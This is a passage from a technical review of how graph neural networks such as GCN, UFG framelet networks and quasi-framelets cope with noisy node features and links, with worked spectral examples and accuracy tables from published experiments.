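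For heavily corrupted features, Fu and colleagues recommended α of about 1.2. The infinite series does not converge at that value, but their model, GSDN-F, stops at the fourth power, and the truncated filter is still usable. It passes frequency 0 about 2.3 times as strongly as frequency 1 at α = 0.6 and about 7.4 times as strongly at α = 1.2, so the larger value gives a stronger low-pass filter. The larger value did best on Cora and Citeseer when noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 was added to the features and 20% of the links were randomly changed.

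Fu and colleagues also used the denoising view to explain why the GCN's self-loops help. They found that Â reduced noise, but I + Aₙ, the filter Kipf and Welling replaced with Â, did not. Scale explains part of this difference. On the ring, I + Aₙ has responses 2, 1, 1 and 0, so it raises noise energy by half, but it also doubles the constant part of the signal. Dividing the output by 2 leaves 3/8 of the noise, close to the GCN's 1/3. Fu and colleagues measured the distance between filtered and clean features, so a change of scale counted as noise even though a classifier's weights can undo it.

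*How Powerful is Implicit Denoising in Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2022) uses the same series with self-loops and calls it Neumann graph convolution, after the Neumann series for a matrix inverse. In its experiments on the citation graphs, c is usually 32 and the series stops at the 16th power. The weights then shrink so slowly that the 16th-power term still has 61% of the weight of the unaveraged features.

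They summarised the effect of the graph in a connectivity factor. If aᵢⱼ is the total weight that node i gives to node j after all the smoothing, then

τᵢ = n Σⱼ aᵢⱼ² / (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ)²,

and τ is the largest τᵢ in the graph. It ranges from 1, when every node weights all nodes equally, to n, when some node uses only its own features. The ratio n/τᵢ can be read as the number of papers that node i effectively averages. For one GCN step on the ring, τᵢ is 4/3 and the ratio is 3, as it should be.

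Liu and colleagues proved that noise in the training features does little harm to a linear model when τ log(n)/n is small. Their theorem compares the model with the best one for the same smoothed features, so it does not account for how much smoothing blurs the differences between classes. By their measure, the ideal graph links every node to every other. Averaging over such a graph removes the most noise, but it also gives all nodes identical features, so no classifier could tell them apart.

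### How much accuracy undefended models lose

The clearest published comparison of undefended models is the binary-noise test by Yang and colleagues from 2022. These are the test accuracies in per cent at each share of poisoned nodes:

| Graph and model | Clean | 5% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 81.5 | 76.7 | 67.8 | 61.0 | 54.5 |
| Cora, wavelet network | 82.8 | 43.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 20.1 |
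| Cora, Chebyshev | 81.2 | 30.6 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 18.1 |
| Cora, spectral CNN | 73.3 | 26.0 | 19.5 | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 70.3 | 62.6 | 47.3 | 39.4 | 31.9 |
| Citeseer, wavelet network | 71.7 | 49.4 | 21.1 | 21.3 | 15.8 |
| Citeseer, Chebyshev | 69.8 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 18.2 | 17.2 |
| Citeseer, spectral CNN | 58.9 | 19.0 | 17.6 | 18.0 | 20.3 |

Yang and colleagues took the clean scores from earlier papers, so some of the drop from the first column to the second may come from differences in software and settings.

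The GCN degrades gradually but still loses 27 points on Cora and 38 on Citeseer by the highest noise level. By the 25% level on Cora, it scores less than the 67.2% that DeepWalk reaches from the links alone. At most noise levels, the other three models are close to random guessing, which would score about 14% on Cora's seven classes and 17% on Citeseer's six.

The Chebyshev network, the spectral CNN and the wavelet network all learn the shape of their filter, whereas the GCN's is fixed. The Chebyshev network learns the coefficients of a polynomial. The spectral CNN, an early design, learns a separate multiplier for every graph frequency, 2,708 in total on Cora. The wavelet network learns a multiplier for each of its wavelets, which are patterns centred on individual nodes.

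A learned response can exceed 1 and so amplify noise. On the ring, a Chebyshev filter with θ₀ = θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 has the responses 1, 0, 0 and 3. It multiplies the energy of white noise by (1 + 0 + 0 + 9)/4 = 2.5 and puts nine tenths of the result into the alternating pattern. The GCN's responses on any graph lie between −1 and 1, so its averaging step cannot increase the noise energy. (The learned weights W can still enlarge the output, but they enlarge signal and noise alike.)

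Training can produce such a filter because labels are scarce. The first term of the Chebyshev polynomial passes on each paper's own features without averaging. With only 140 labelled papers and a dictionary of 1,433 words, some false words will by chance occur mostly in training papers of one class. A network can fit the training labels by relying on those words, but it then fails on the test papers. A GCN can make the same mistake, but only with features in which averaging has already reduced the noise. Fu and colleagues found that, even without added noise, raising the polynomial's degree from 2 to 4 lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 73.3% on PubMed, which has 60 training labels.

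The Chebyshev network's 51-point loss in the table is nevertheless suspiciously large if only 5% of Cora's papers have corrupt features. Corruption can spread between neighbours, and a neighbourhood of 20 papers has a 64% chance of containing at least one corrupt paper. But the GCN, which also uses features from up to two links away, lost only five points.

Unsuitable settings could explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues say they tuned all models on the validation set, but they report only one set of values per graph, such as 32 hidden units and a learning rate of 0.01 for Cora and Citeseer. They do not say whether they retuned the baselines at each noise level. Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, would be an obvious remedy for a filter that amplifies noise. The order of the models is credible, since Fu and colleagues also found the Chebyshev network to be the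 weakest under Gaussian noise on Cora and Citeseer, but the size of the gap may be due as much to tuning as to the filters.

Their Gaussian test on PubMed supports this suspicion. The wavelet network scored between 19.6% and 20.9%, well below the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes. A model that assigns every paper to one class scores that class's share of the test set, so the network was probably predicting one rare class. The GCN scored 44.1%, 42.6% and 41.1% at the three noise levels, compared with 79.0% on clean data. Quadrupling the standard deviation lowered its accuracy by only three points, so even the lowest noise level had destroyed most of the useful signal. Both framelet networks stayed within 1.3 points of the GCN at every noise level.

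### When the links do the work

Liu and colleagues flipped individual entries instead of poisoning whole nodes, and trained on the result. On Cora, a flip probability of 0.1 leaves an average paper with about 16 true words and 141 false ones. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model on Cora | Flip probability 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 21.2 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| GCN | 22.9 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
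| GAT | 70.1 | 65.6 | 60.0 |
| S²GC | 75.0 | 71.5 | 63.8 |
| Neumann graph convolution | 77.5 | 75.3 | 65.7 |

GAT (graph attention network) learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and S²GC averages over many steps before a linear classifier. Averaging over too few papers cannot explain why the GCN scored 47 points less than GAT at the lowest flip probability, because GAT normally has two layers as well. Liu and colleagues ran the baselines with the settings from their original papers but adjusted the depth and c of their own model between flip probabilities. The GCN may have failed to train on features of an unfamiliar scale.

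At a flip probability of 0.4, only about 2% of the words in the table are true, yet Neumann graph convolution still classified 65.7% of papers correctly. Another of their experiments suggests how. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 to Cora's 0/1 features, normalised the rows, and got accuracies of 66.1%, 65.5% and 66.2% respectively. Noise with a standard deviation of 100 leaves practically nothing of a 0/1 feature, so the words cannot have produced these scores.

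The links can still help the classifier identify a paper's class, and the noise helps too. Each paper's row of random numbers identifies that paper. Averaging over up to 16 links mixes these rows, so papers in the same part of the graph end up with similar mixtures. The classifier can then learn from the labelled papers which parts of the graph belong to which class. The result is about 66%, close to DeepWalk's score.

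Normalisation and depth both affect how well this works. On PubMed at the highest noise level, Neumann graph convolution scored 62.1% with row normalisation and 37.4% without it. With noise of standard deviation 1, deeper versions were more accurate, particularly on PubMed. On clean features, depth made little difference on Cora and PubMed, but too much depth lowered accuracy on Citeseer, as the bias term predicts.

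If averaging is what protects a GCN, it should lose less on graphs with more links per node. Liu and colleagues also tested two networks of co-authors and ogbn-products, a network of 2.4 million products that customers buy together:

| Graph | Links per node | GCN, noise 0.1 | GCN, noise 1 | Features only, noise 0.1 | Features only, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor-CS | 8.9 | 87.3 | 61.3 | 82.5 | 22.3 |
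| Coauthor-Phy | 14.4 | 94.2 | 78.6 | 81.6 | 47.0 |
| ogbn-products | 50.5 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 59.7 | 38.1 |

The noise level is a standard deviation. As expected, the GCN loses less accuracy as the number of links rises, falling by 26, 16 and 3 points on the three graphs. But the network without links also loses less on the graphs with more links, so their features must tolerate noise better. The GCN's drop is 43%, 45% and 13% of that network's drop, so only the densest graph stands out. On the two co-author graphs, the GCN's accuracy at the higher noise level had a standard deviation of more than 10 points between runs.

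### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Random noise does much less harm when it is added after training. The 2026 benchmark by Guo and colleagues uses text embeddings and adds noise to the features only once the models are trained. At the highest noise level, twice each feature's standard deviation, the three ordinary graph networks (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) still scored between 74.2% and 77.4% on PubMed. The GCN that Yang and colleagues trained on noisy PubMed features scored at most 44.1%.

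Several differences between the two experiments favour the first. Its models were trained on clean data, so they could not fit the noise. Averaging over a PubMed paper and its four or five neighbours reduces the noise from 2 to about 0.85 times a feature's standard deviation. The classifier then combines 768 features with independent noise, which cancels more of it. Less noise cancels this way with sparse word counts, because only a few words indicate a given paper's subject.

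Not all models that use links are stable in this test. OFA, a model pretrained on many graphs to handle several kinds of task, lost an average of 12.0 points across four graphs at the same noise level. Guo and colleagues concluded that robustness depends on which part of the input is damaged, and that models that withstand noisy features may not withstand missing links.

The kind of feature damage matters too. Rao, Wa and Athavale (2026), in *Graph Hopfield Networks*, tested several models on Amazon Photo, a graph of products that customers buy together, at a corruption level of 50%:

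| Model | Clean | Additive noise | Masked features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 89.7 | 89.7 | 81.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 93.9 | 93.6 | 73.3 |
| APPNP | 92.2 | 91.8 | 65.0 |
| GIN | 92.6 | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| Features only | 88.5 | 86.6 | 70.7 |

The GCN lost nothing to additive noise and 8.5 points to masking. The network without links lost only 1.9 points to the same noise, which was evidently mild for these features, so the GCN's first result is limited evidence for averaging. Masking was a harder test, and the network without links lost 17.8 points to it, about twice as many as the GCN.

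Averaging is less effective against masking because the error does not have mean zero. If each entry x becomes 0 with probability p, its expected value is (1 − p)x. Averaging over neighbours reduces the random variation around that value but cannot restore x. At p = 0.5 every feature has half its original value on average, so weights and thresholds that a model learned from unmasked features no longer suit its inputs.

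The other models show that using neighbours is not enough. APPNP lost 27 points and did worse under masking than the network without links. It makes a prediction from each node's own features and then averages the predictions, so its learned layers receive the damaged features before any averaging. GraphSAGE, which handles a node's own features separately from its neighbours', lost 21 points. Both results fit NT and Maehara's argument for filtering before learning. GIN, which adds up neighbours' features instead of averaging them, lost only 1.5 points, which their argument does not explain.

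A model can also avoid feature noise by not using features. *How Do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network* (Lapenna and De Bacco, 2025) compared graph neural networks with stochastic block models, which assign nodes to communities and estimate how likely each pair of communities is to be linked. The models had to predict missing links, not classes. The graph networks did worse than the block models when the features were noisy or had few dimensions. Two of the three block models use only the links, while a graph network needs some feature table as input even when the available one is poor.

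## Splitting features into frequency bands and thresholding them

A GCN weakens high graph frequencies by the same factors across the whole graph, so it reduces real differences between a paper and its neighbours along with the noise. The undecimated framelet network (UFG), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2021, splits the features into frequency bands, computes a coefficient for every node in every band, and removes the small high-frequency coefficients. The filtering can therefore vary across the graph, and a difference between a paper and its neighbours can survive if it is large enough.

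### One low-pass band and two high-pass bands

The standard version splits the features twice. It first stretches the graph frequencies so that the largest becomes π. If ξ is the stretched frequency, the first split uses the filter responses cos(ξ/2) for the low part and sin(ξ/2) for the high part. The second split divides the low part again, using the same two functions at half the frequency. This gives three bands:

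- low-pass: cos(ξ/2) cos(ξ/4)
- high-pass, level 2: cos(ξ/2) sin(ξ/4)
- high-pass, level 1: sin(ξ/2)

(Papers differ in how they order the scales. This is the order that Yang and colleagues use.) On the ring of four papers, the responses are:

| Graph frequency | Low-pass | High-pass, level 2 | High-pass, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (twice) | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

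For a word that occurs only in paper 1, written (1, 0, 0, 0), they produce these coefficients:

| Band | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass | 0.58 | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| High-pass, level 2 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.14 | 0 |
| High-pass, level 1 | 0.60 | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

Paper 1 has the largest high-pass coefficient because its value differs from both neighbours' values. A graph Fourier transform would give 1/2 at all four frequencies, and these coefficients would not show which paper contains the word.

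### Why the reconstruction is exact

The four original values have become twelve coefficients, but their total energy is still 1. A set of framelets that preserves the energy of every signal is called tight. Luo, Mo and Pan (2024) point out in *Learning Adaptive Multiresolution Transforms via Meta-Framelet-based Graph Convolutional Network* that tightness is a weaker requirement than orthogonality, so it allows more coefficients than nodes.

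The framelets are tight because the squared responses add up to 1 at every frequency:

cos²(ξ/2) [cos²(ξ/4) + sin²(ξ/4)] + sin²(ξ/2) = 1.

To reconstruct the signal, the network passes each band through its own filter a second time and adds the results. Let Φ be the three band matrices U gₖ(Λ) Uᵀ stacked on top of one another. Then

ΦᵀΦ = U (g₀² + g₁² + g₂²) Uᵀ = UUᵀ = I,

so Φᵀ(Φx) = x for any signal x. Splitting the features therefore loses nothing, and any change to them comes from what the network does to the coefficients before reconstruction. In practice, UFG replaces the sines and cosines with Chebyshev polynomials to avoid computing eigenvectors, which makes the reconstruction very slightly inexact.

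### The learned filter and the threshold

One layer of the shrinkage version of UFG computes

H′ = Φᵀ S(θ ⊙ ΦHW).

As in a GCN, W mixes the features within each node. Φ splits the result into bands, and the learned filter θ multiplies each coefficient. θ contains one number for each node in each band, or 3 × 2,708 = 8,124 on Cora. S then shrinks the high-pass coefficients and leaves the low-pass ones unchanged, and Φᵀ reconstructs the features. A second version omits S and applies ReLU after the reconstruction.

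Shrinkage is soft thresholding:

S(x) = sign(x) · max(|x| − t, 0), with t = σ√(2 log N)/√N.

For Cora, N = 2,708 and √(2 log N) = 3.98. With σ = 1 the threshold t is 3.98/52.04, or about 0.076. Some sample coefficients change as follows:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| −0.07 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.024 |
| −0.50 | −0.424 |

The formula comes from the statistician David Donoho's work on one-dimensional signals in the 1990s. Among N independent Gaussian values with standard deviation s, the largest is unlikely to be much above s√(2 log N), so a threshold at that value removes nearly all pure noise. Donoho's method first divides the data by √N, which is why √N appears in the threshold. The UFG layer does not do this, so with σ = 1 its threshold on Cora suits coefficients whose noise has a standard deviation of 1/52, or 0.019.

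The threshold also falls as the graph grows, to 0.012 on ogbn-arxiv for the same σ. The network can offset the threshold's effect, because W and θ rescale the coefficients before S is applied. In UFG, σ is therefore a setting to tune rather than an estimate of the feature noise.

### When small coefficients are noise

Thresholding works well when the signal produces a few large coefficients and the noise many small ones. Smooth features on a homophilous graph have little energy in the high-pass bands, while white Gaussian noise spreads over all nodes. Even then, the threshold may be too high. According to scikit-image's *Wavelet denoising*, a guide to the same technique for images, this threshold tends to make the result too smooth.

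Sparse binary flips violate the assumption because each flip changes an entry by a full unit. In the ring example, (1, 0, 0, 0) could represent a real word in paper 1 or a false one. Its coefficients are the same in both cases, so no threshold can tell them apart. Thresholding at 0.2 gives a reconstruction of about (0.73, 0.12, 0.02, 0.12), while one GCN step gives (0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33). A false word in paper 1 therefore keeps 73% of its strength there after thresholding, compared with 33% after the GCN step.

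The problem is less severe in UFG if flips are spread evenly, because W adds up many words before thresholding. With 5% of Cora's entries flipped, each sum includes about 71 false words, and a sum of many independent errors is closer to Gaussian than a single error. Heavy damage to a few papers is harder to remove, because those papers have large coefficients that pass the threshold, while clean papers lose their small ones.

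Thresholding cannot remove much more Gaussian noise than a GCN does. On the ring, if the threshold is high enough to remove every high-pass coefficient and θ is 1 throughout, 34% of the energy of white noise remains, compared with 33% after one GCN step. However, thresholding may preserve more real detail for a similar reduction in noise.

### The original tests

Zheng and colleagues tested UFG by flipping features on Cora and Citeseer and adding Gaussian noise to PubMed's features. In separate tests, they added or removed links on all three graphs. They compared both versions of UFG with a GCN and a GAT, all with two layers. On noisy features, both versions were more accurate than the GCN and GAT and varied less between runs. The shrinkage version did best. With corrupted links, UFG was slightly worse only when more than half of the links were missing.

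These results are hard to check because they appear only as curves, and the public code's instructions include commands for the clean-data results but not for the noise tests.

The noise tests also used much lower thresholds than the clean tests. With σ between 0.05 and 0.15, the thresholds on Cora were 0.004 to 0.011. This range of σ is reasonable for light noise. Flipping 5% of Cora's entries and then normalising the rows gives each entry noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0025, which corresponds to σ = 0.13 before W changes the scale.

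On clean data, with σ = 1, shrinkage lowers accuracy slightly:

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| GAT | 83.0 | 72.5 | 79.0 |
| UFG with ReLU | 83.6 | 72.7 | 79.9 |
| UFG with shrinkage | 83.0 | 71.0 | 79.4 |

The loss in accuracy is larger on ogbn-arxiv, where shrinkage reaches 70.0% and ReLU 72.0%. In return, shrinkage keeps only 47.7% of the non-zero coefficients on Cora, 39.0% on Citeseer and 64.2% on ogbn-arxiv. If these shares include the low-pass band, which is never cut and makes up a third of all coefficients on Cora and Citeseer, about a fifth of the high-pass coefficients survive on Cora and less than a tenth on Citeseer. Most high-pass coefficients are evidently unnecessary on clean citation graphs, but they are not entirely useless, since accuracy on ogbn-arxiv generally rose a little as the network kept more of them.

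### The failure on Citeseer

Yang and colleagues included UFG in their 2022 binary-noise test. The table gives its accuracy at each share of poisoned nodes and the difference from the GCN in points:

| | 5% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, UFG | 75.6 | 70.6 | 66.9 | 60.6 |
| Difference from GCN | −1.1 | +2.8 | +5.9 | +6.1 |
| Citeseer, UFG | 61.6 | 40.8 | 26.0 | 23.5 |
| Difference from GCN | −0.9 | −6.5 | −13.4 | −8.4 |

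On Cora, the result broadly supports the original claim, except at the lowest noise level. On Citeseer, UFG is worse than an undefended GCN at every noise level. From 15% noise upwards, it also scores below the 43.2% that DeepWalk gets using only Citeseer's links. At 15%, the standard deviation across runs is 7 points, so training probably succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

Two of the four authors, Xuebin Zheng and Junbin Gao, had also worked on the original UFG paper, so they knew the model well. But they were using it as the baseline for a new method.

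A second experiment shows a weaker version of the same pattern. In *Graph Denoising with Framelet Regularizer*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2021) corrupted both features and links at a level of 25%. On Citeseer, UFG with shrinkage scored 32.2% and the GCN 34.2%. On Cora, they scored 55.2% and 54.3%. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs, and UFG does not have the clear lead it had in the 2021 curves. This team also included several of the researchers who introduced UFG.

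No published experiment isolates the cause of the Citeseer failure, so the following explanations are conjecture.

**Tuning.** UFG has a setting called the dilation, the factor by which the frequency scale changes between levels. On clean data it makes little difference. On noisy Cora, Yang and colleagues found that it matters:

| Noise on Cora | UFG, dilation 1.1 | UFG, dilation 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
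| 15% binary | 70.6 | 69.6 |
| 30% binary | 66.4 | 61.8 |
| 50% binary | 60.6 | 57.3 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 5 | 62.1 | 57.5 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 20 | 54.4 | 51.4 |

A smaller dilation narrows the low-pass band, so more of the noise falls in the bands where the threshold applies. The Cora scores at 15% and 50% in the comparison with the GCN are identical to those for dilation 1.1, the better setting. Yang and colleagues do not state which dilation they used on Citeseer. A bad choice might explain a few points of the 13-point difference there, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

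They do not report the threshold σ either. A value that suits Cora could be too low for Citeseer, where the same flip rate adds far more false words to each paper. It could also be too high, and the network would then lose real detail and keep the noise in the low-pass band.

**High-pass bands that carry noise.** Zheng and colleagues start training with every entry of θ between 0.9 and 1.1. If every entry were 1 and there were no threshold, the layer would reconstruct its input exactly and compute HW without using the links. A GCN averages over neighbours from the first training step, whereas UFG has to learn to average by lowering the high-pass part of θ.

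Training on clean Cora increases the low-pass part of θ and shrinks the high-pass part. On noisy Citeseer, the network may instead fit its 120 training labels by relying on false words, as a Chebyshev network can. Citeseer also has 2.8 links per paper, compared with 4.0 on Cora, so a labelled paper has fewer neighbours through which to influence θ.

*Node-Oriented Proactive Spectral Modulation* (2026) gives a related warning that a filter with separate parameters for each node risks memorising random noise if it has N² free parameters per layer. UFG has only 3N, so the risk should be smaller, but that is still 9,981 parameters on Citeseer. Repeating the Citeseer test with the high-pass part of θ fixed at zero would show whether this explanation is right.

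Later framelet networks changed the design but did not resolve this question. Luo and colleagues objected that UFG's bands are fixed by hand, and trained a network to choose the band boundaries for each graph. *A Magnetic Framelet-Based Convolutional Neural Network for Directed Graphs* (Lin and Gao, 2022) extended framelets to directed graphs. Its network was more accurate than a GCN at every level of Gaussian noise tested on Cora-ML, a version of Cora, but the paper did not include UFG in this comparison or test binary flips.

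### A regulariser for noisy features and links

Zhou and colleagues used the same framelets in a different way. Instead of thresholding coefficients once inside a convolution, their method, DoT (short for "double-term"), searches for clean features F and a clean set of link weights Z that together explain the observed features X. It minimises

Σₖ νₖ‖ΦₖF‖₁ + ‖Z‖₁ + γ‖R‖₂,₁ + (β/2)‖F − X‖²

subject to F = ZF + R, where Z has zeros on its diagonal and rows that sum to 1.

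The first term adds up the absolute values of the framelet coefficients in each band k. The low-pass weight is zero, and each further high-pass level has a quarter of the previous level's weight. The last term keeps F close to the observed features. Both terms weight errors at well-connected nodes more heavily, because those nodes affect more neighbours.

The first term penalises absolute differences, so one difference of 1 adds as much to the penalty as ten differences of 0.1. In the denoising problem behind the GCN, which penalises squared differences, the single large difference adds ten times as much as the ten small ones combined. The method can therefore remove many small fluctuations and still leave a sharp boundary between two classes. *Generalized Laplacian Regularized Framelet Graph Neural Networks* (Shao, Han and colleagues, 2022) later made the penalty adjustable, from absolute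 differences at p = 1 to squared differences at p = 2.

The two middle terms deal with the links. The constraint F = ZF + R requires each node's features to be a combination of other nodes' features, weighted by Z, plus a remainder R. The penalty on Z favours combinations of only a few nodes. The penalty on R acts on whole rows, so that most nodes fit their neighbours well and most of the mismatch falls on a few nodes, mainly those with few links.

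It is difficult to minimise all these terms at once. Zhou and colleagues use ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which introduces separate copies of the unknowns, updates them in turn, and keeps a running record of how far the copies disagree. Let Q be a copy of the framelet coefficients ΦF, and Y a copy of Z. Each iteration has six steps:

1. Solve a linear system for F, which balances closeness to X against agreement with Q, Y and R.
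2. Soft-threshold the entries of Y to get Z, and set its diagonal to zero.
3. Compute the new remainder and shorten each of its rows by a fixed amount, so that short rows become zero. This gives R.
4. Solve a second linear system for Y, which keeps its row sums near 1.
5. Soft-threshold the high-pass coefficients of F to get Q, with a higher threshold at nodes with more links.
6. Update the record of disagreements and increase the penalty for them.

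If only the features are noisy, steps 2 to 4 are unnecessary. Step 1 also becomes easy because the matrix to invert is diagonal when ΦᵀΦ = I, so the method can update each node separately.

Zhou and colleagues proved that the iterations converge to a critical point if F stays bounded. This point may not be the best solution because the product ZF makes the problem non-convex. Their experiments stopped after ten iterations, fewer than the usual 30 to 40.

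### What the regulariser recovers

In the experiments, the regulariser sat between the two convolution layers of an existing network, so it cleaned the hidden features and not the original words. Zhou and colleagues corrupted the data before training. They applied binary noise at a level of 25% to Cora and Citeseer, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to Wiki-CS, a graph of 11,701 Wikipedia articles about computer science. On all three graphs they deleted 12.5% of the links and added the same number of false ones. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

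| Network and graph | No regulariser | Full regulariser | Feature part only | Link part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 54.3 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 53.2 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 34.2 | 48.2 | 45.1 | 35.2 |
| GCN, Wiki-CS | 62.3 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 62.6 |
| UFG with shrinkage, Cora | 55.2 | 61.9 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| UFG with shrinkage, Citeseer | 32.2 | 45.1 | 43.1 | 34.6 |
| UFG with shrinkage, Wiki-CS | 56.6 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.9 |

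On clean data the GCN scored 82.2% on Cora, 72.3% on Citeseer and 78.8% on Wiki-CS. The full regulariser therefore recovered a little over a third of the lost accuracy on Cora and Citeseer, and about a sixth on Wiki-CS. Nearly all the gain came from the feature part. A variant that penalised squared differences between neighbours hardly helped the GCN on Cora (54.6%) or Citeseer (34.7%), since the GCN already does that kind of smoothing.

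Extra tuning may account for some of the gain. Zhou and colleagues chose the best learning rate and weight decay for each network, then searched up to 125 combinations of settings for the regulariser. They ran no equivalent search for the undefended networks.

Splitting the features into framelet bands probably did not cause the Citeseer failure, since the feature part of the regulariser uses the same kind of framelets and raised UFG's accuracy there by 11 points. The regulariser differs from UFG in how it treats the coefficients. It has no learned multipliers that can let noise through, and it sets its thresholds together with a penalty for departing from the observed features.

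Zhou and colleagues also raised the noise level to 50% and corrupted only the features or only the links. With noisy features, the feature part alone did best and the full regulariser came second, since the links needed no repair. With noisy links, the full regulariser and the link part did best. They left UFG with shrinkage out of this test because they considered it already proven that it could smooth out large noise. A few months later, Yang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 23.5% for UFG on Citeseer at that noise level.

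## Choosing the cut-off frequency directly: quasi-framelets

UFG's bands overlap widely. Halfway up the stretched frequency scale, at ξ = π/2, the first split divides a component's energy equally between the low and high parts. Deleting one band to remove noise above a known frequency therefore also weakens components below that frequency. In 2022 Yang and colleagues proposed the quasi-framelet network (QUFG), in which the designer chooses each band's response directly. QUFG removes noise placed above its cut-off, but it is much less effective against random noise, which also has components below the cut-off.

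### Two families of filter responses

QUFG starts from a set of filter responses g₀, g₁, …, g_K on the interval from 0 to π. They can have any shape as long as

g₀(ξ)² + g₁(ξ)² + … + g_K(ξ)² = 1

at every ξ, with g₀ falling from 1 to 0 and g_K rising from 0 to 1. UFG's cos(ξ/2) and sin(ξ/2) also satisfy this condition, but there the responses come from a filter bank chosen beforehand. Yang and colleagues work in the opposite direction and propose two families of responses.

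The sigmoid family has two bands:

g₁(ξ)² = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(ξ/π − 1/2))), g₀(ξ)² = 1 − g₁(ξ)².

The parameter α sets how steep the transition is. At α = 20, the value used in the experiments, the high band's share of the energy rises from 10% at ξ = 0.39π to 90% at ξ = 0.61π. The responses don't quite reach 0 and 1 at the ends of the interval, but the error is negligible.

The entropy family has three bands:

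- middle: g₁(ξ)² = 4α(ξ/π)(1 − ξ/π)
- low: g₀(ξ)² = 1 − g₁(ξ)² up to ξ = π/2, and 0 above it
- high: g₂(ξ)² = 0 up to ξ = π/2, and 1 − g₁(ξ)² above it

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and is the middle band's share of the energy at π/2. (The name is loose. At α = 1 the middle response squared is a parabola that resembles the binary entropy function but is not equal to it.)

If α = 1, all three responses are continuous. For any smaller α, g₀ drops from √(1 − α) to zero at π/2, and g₂ jumps from zero to √(1 − α). The jump is 0.5 at α = 0.75 and 0.95 at α = 0.1. Yang and colleagues give 0.75 as their usual setting but used 0.1 in at least one noise test, and the two values produce very different filters.

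### Where the cut-off falls on the graph

The cut-off is at ξ = π/2, but a graph's frequencies λ lie between 0 and 2. Yang and colleagues convert λ to ξ by ξ = λ/2^m, where m is the smallest value that brings the largest frequency to π or below. They do not state whether m must be a whole number. If it must, m = 0 on a graph whose largest frequency is 2, so ξ = λ and no component reaches π. In the appendix on UFG, Zheng and colleagues let the corresponding exponent take any real value, so the largest frequency can be exactly π.

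The dilation matters too if it replaces the 2 in this formula. For a graph with a largest frequency of 2, the possibilities are:

| Exponent m | Dilation | Graph frequency of the cut-off | ξ at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number | 2 or 2.5 | 1.57 | 2 |
| Whole number | 1.1 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
| Any real number | Any | 1 | π |

A user's filter could therefore have its cut-off anywhere from the middle of the spectrum to more than three quarters of the way up. In the public UFG code, the dilation and the number of levels are command-line options, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the defaults are only for Cora. QUFG has no comparable public code that would show which conversion its experiments used.

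### Splitting the low band again

Like UFG, QUFG can split its low band repeatedly. The second level uses the same responses at ξ/2, the third at ξ/4, and so on. With two levels, the entropy family gives five bands:

- g₂(ξ) and g₁(ξ) from the first level
- g₀(ξ)g₂(ξ/2), g₀(ξ)g₁(ξ/2) and g₀(ξ)g₀(ξ/2) from the second

As in UFG, the total response after reconstruction is the sum of the squares. The three second-level bands contribute

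g₀(ξ)² [g₀(ξ/2)² + g₁(ξ/2)² + g₂(ξ/2)²] = g₀(ξ)²,

because the bracket equals 1. Adding the first-level bands gives g₀(ξ)² + g₁(ξ)² + g₂(ξ)² = 1. Any number of levels collapses in the same way, from the last to the first, and this is how Yang and colleagues prove exact reconstruction.

The reconstruction proof depends on the factors g₀ carried over from earlier levels. In a second theorem, Yang and colleagues list equivalent conditions for tightness but define the framelets at each level without those factors. The bands of a single level then contain all the signal's energy, so adding another level counts some of it twice. The conditions therefore generally fail when there is more than one level, but this does not affect the reconstruction proof.

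One of the five bands, g₀(ξ)g₂(ξ/2), is always empty. Because g₀(ξ) is zero above π/2, only components with ξ ≤ π/2 reach the second level. For these components, ξ/2 ≤ π/4, where g₂ is zero. The top band at every later level is empty for the same reason.

### What deleting the top band removes

To cut off high frequencies, the network sets the first-level top band to zero before reconstruction. If it changes nothing else, the remaining response is 1 − g₂(ξ)². For UFG, the same deletion leaves cos²(ξ/2). The table compares the filters, with no threshold and every learned multiplier equal to 1:

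| ξ | UFG | Sigmoid, α = 20 | Entropy, α = 0.1 | Entropy, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| π/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| π | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both entropy filters preserve everything up to π/2, but only the one with α = 0.1 removes most of what lies above it. With α = 0.75, the response is still 0.75 just above the cut-off, and at ξ = 2 it is more than twice UFG's. If ξ = λ, 69% of the signal at the highest possible graph frequency survives the deletion.

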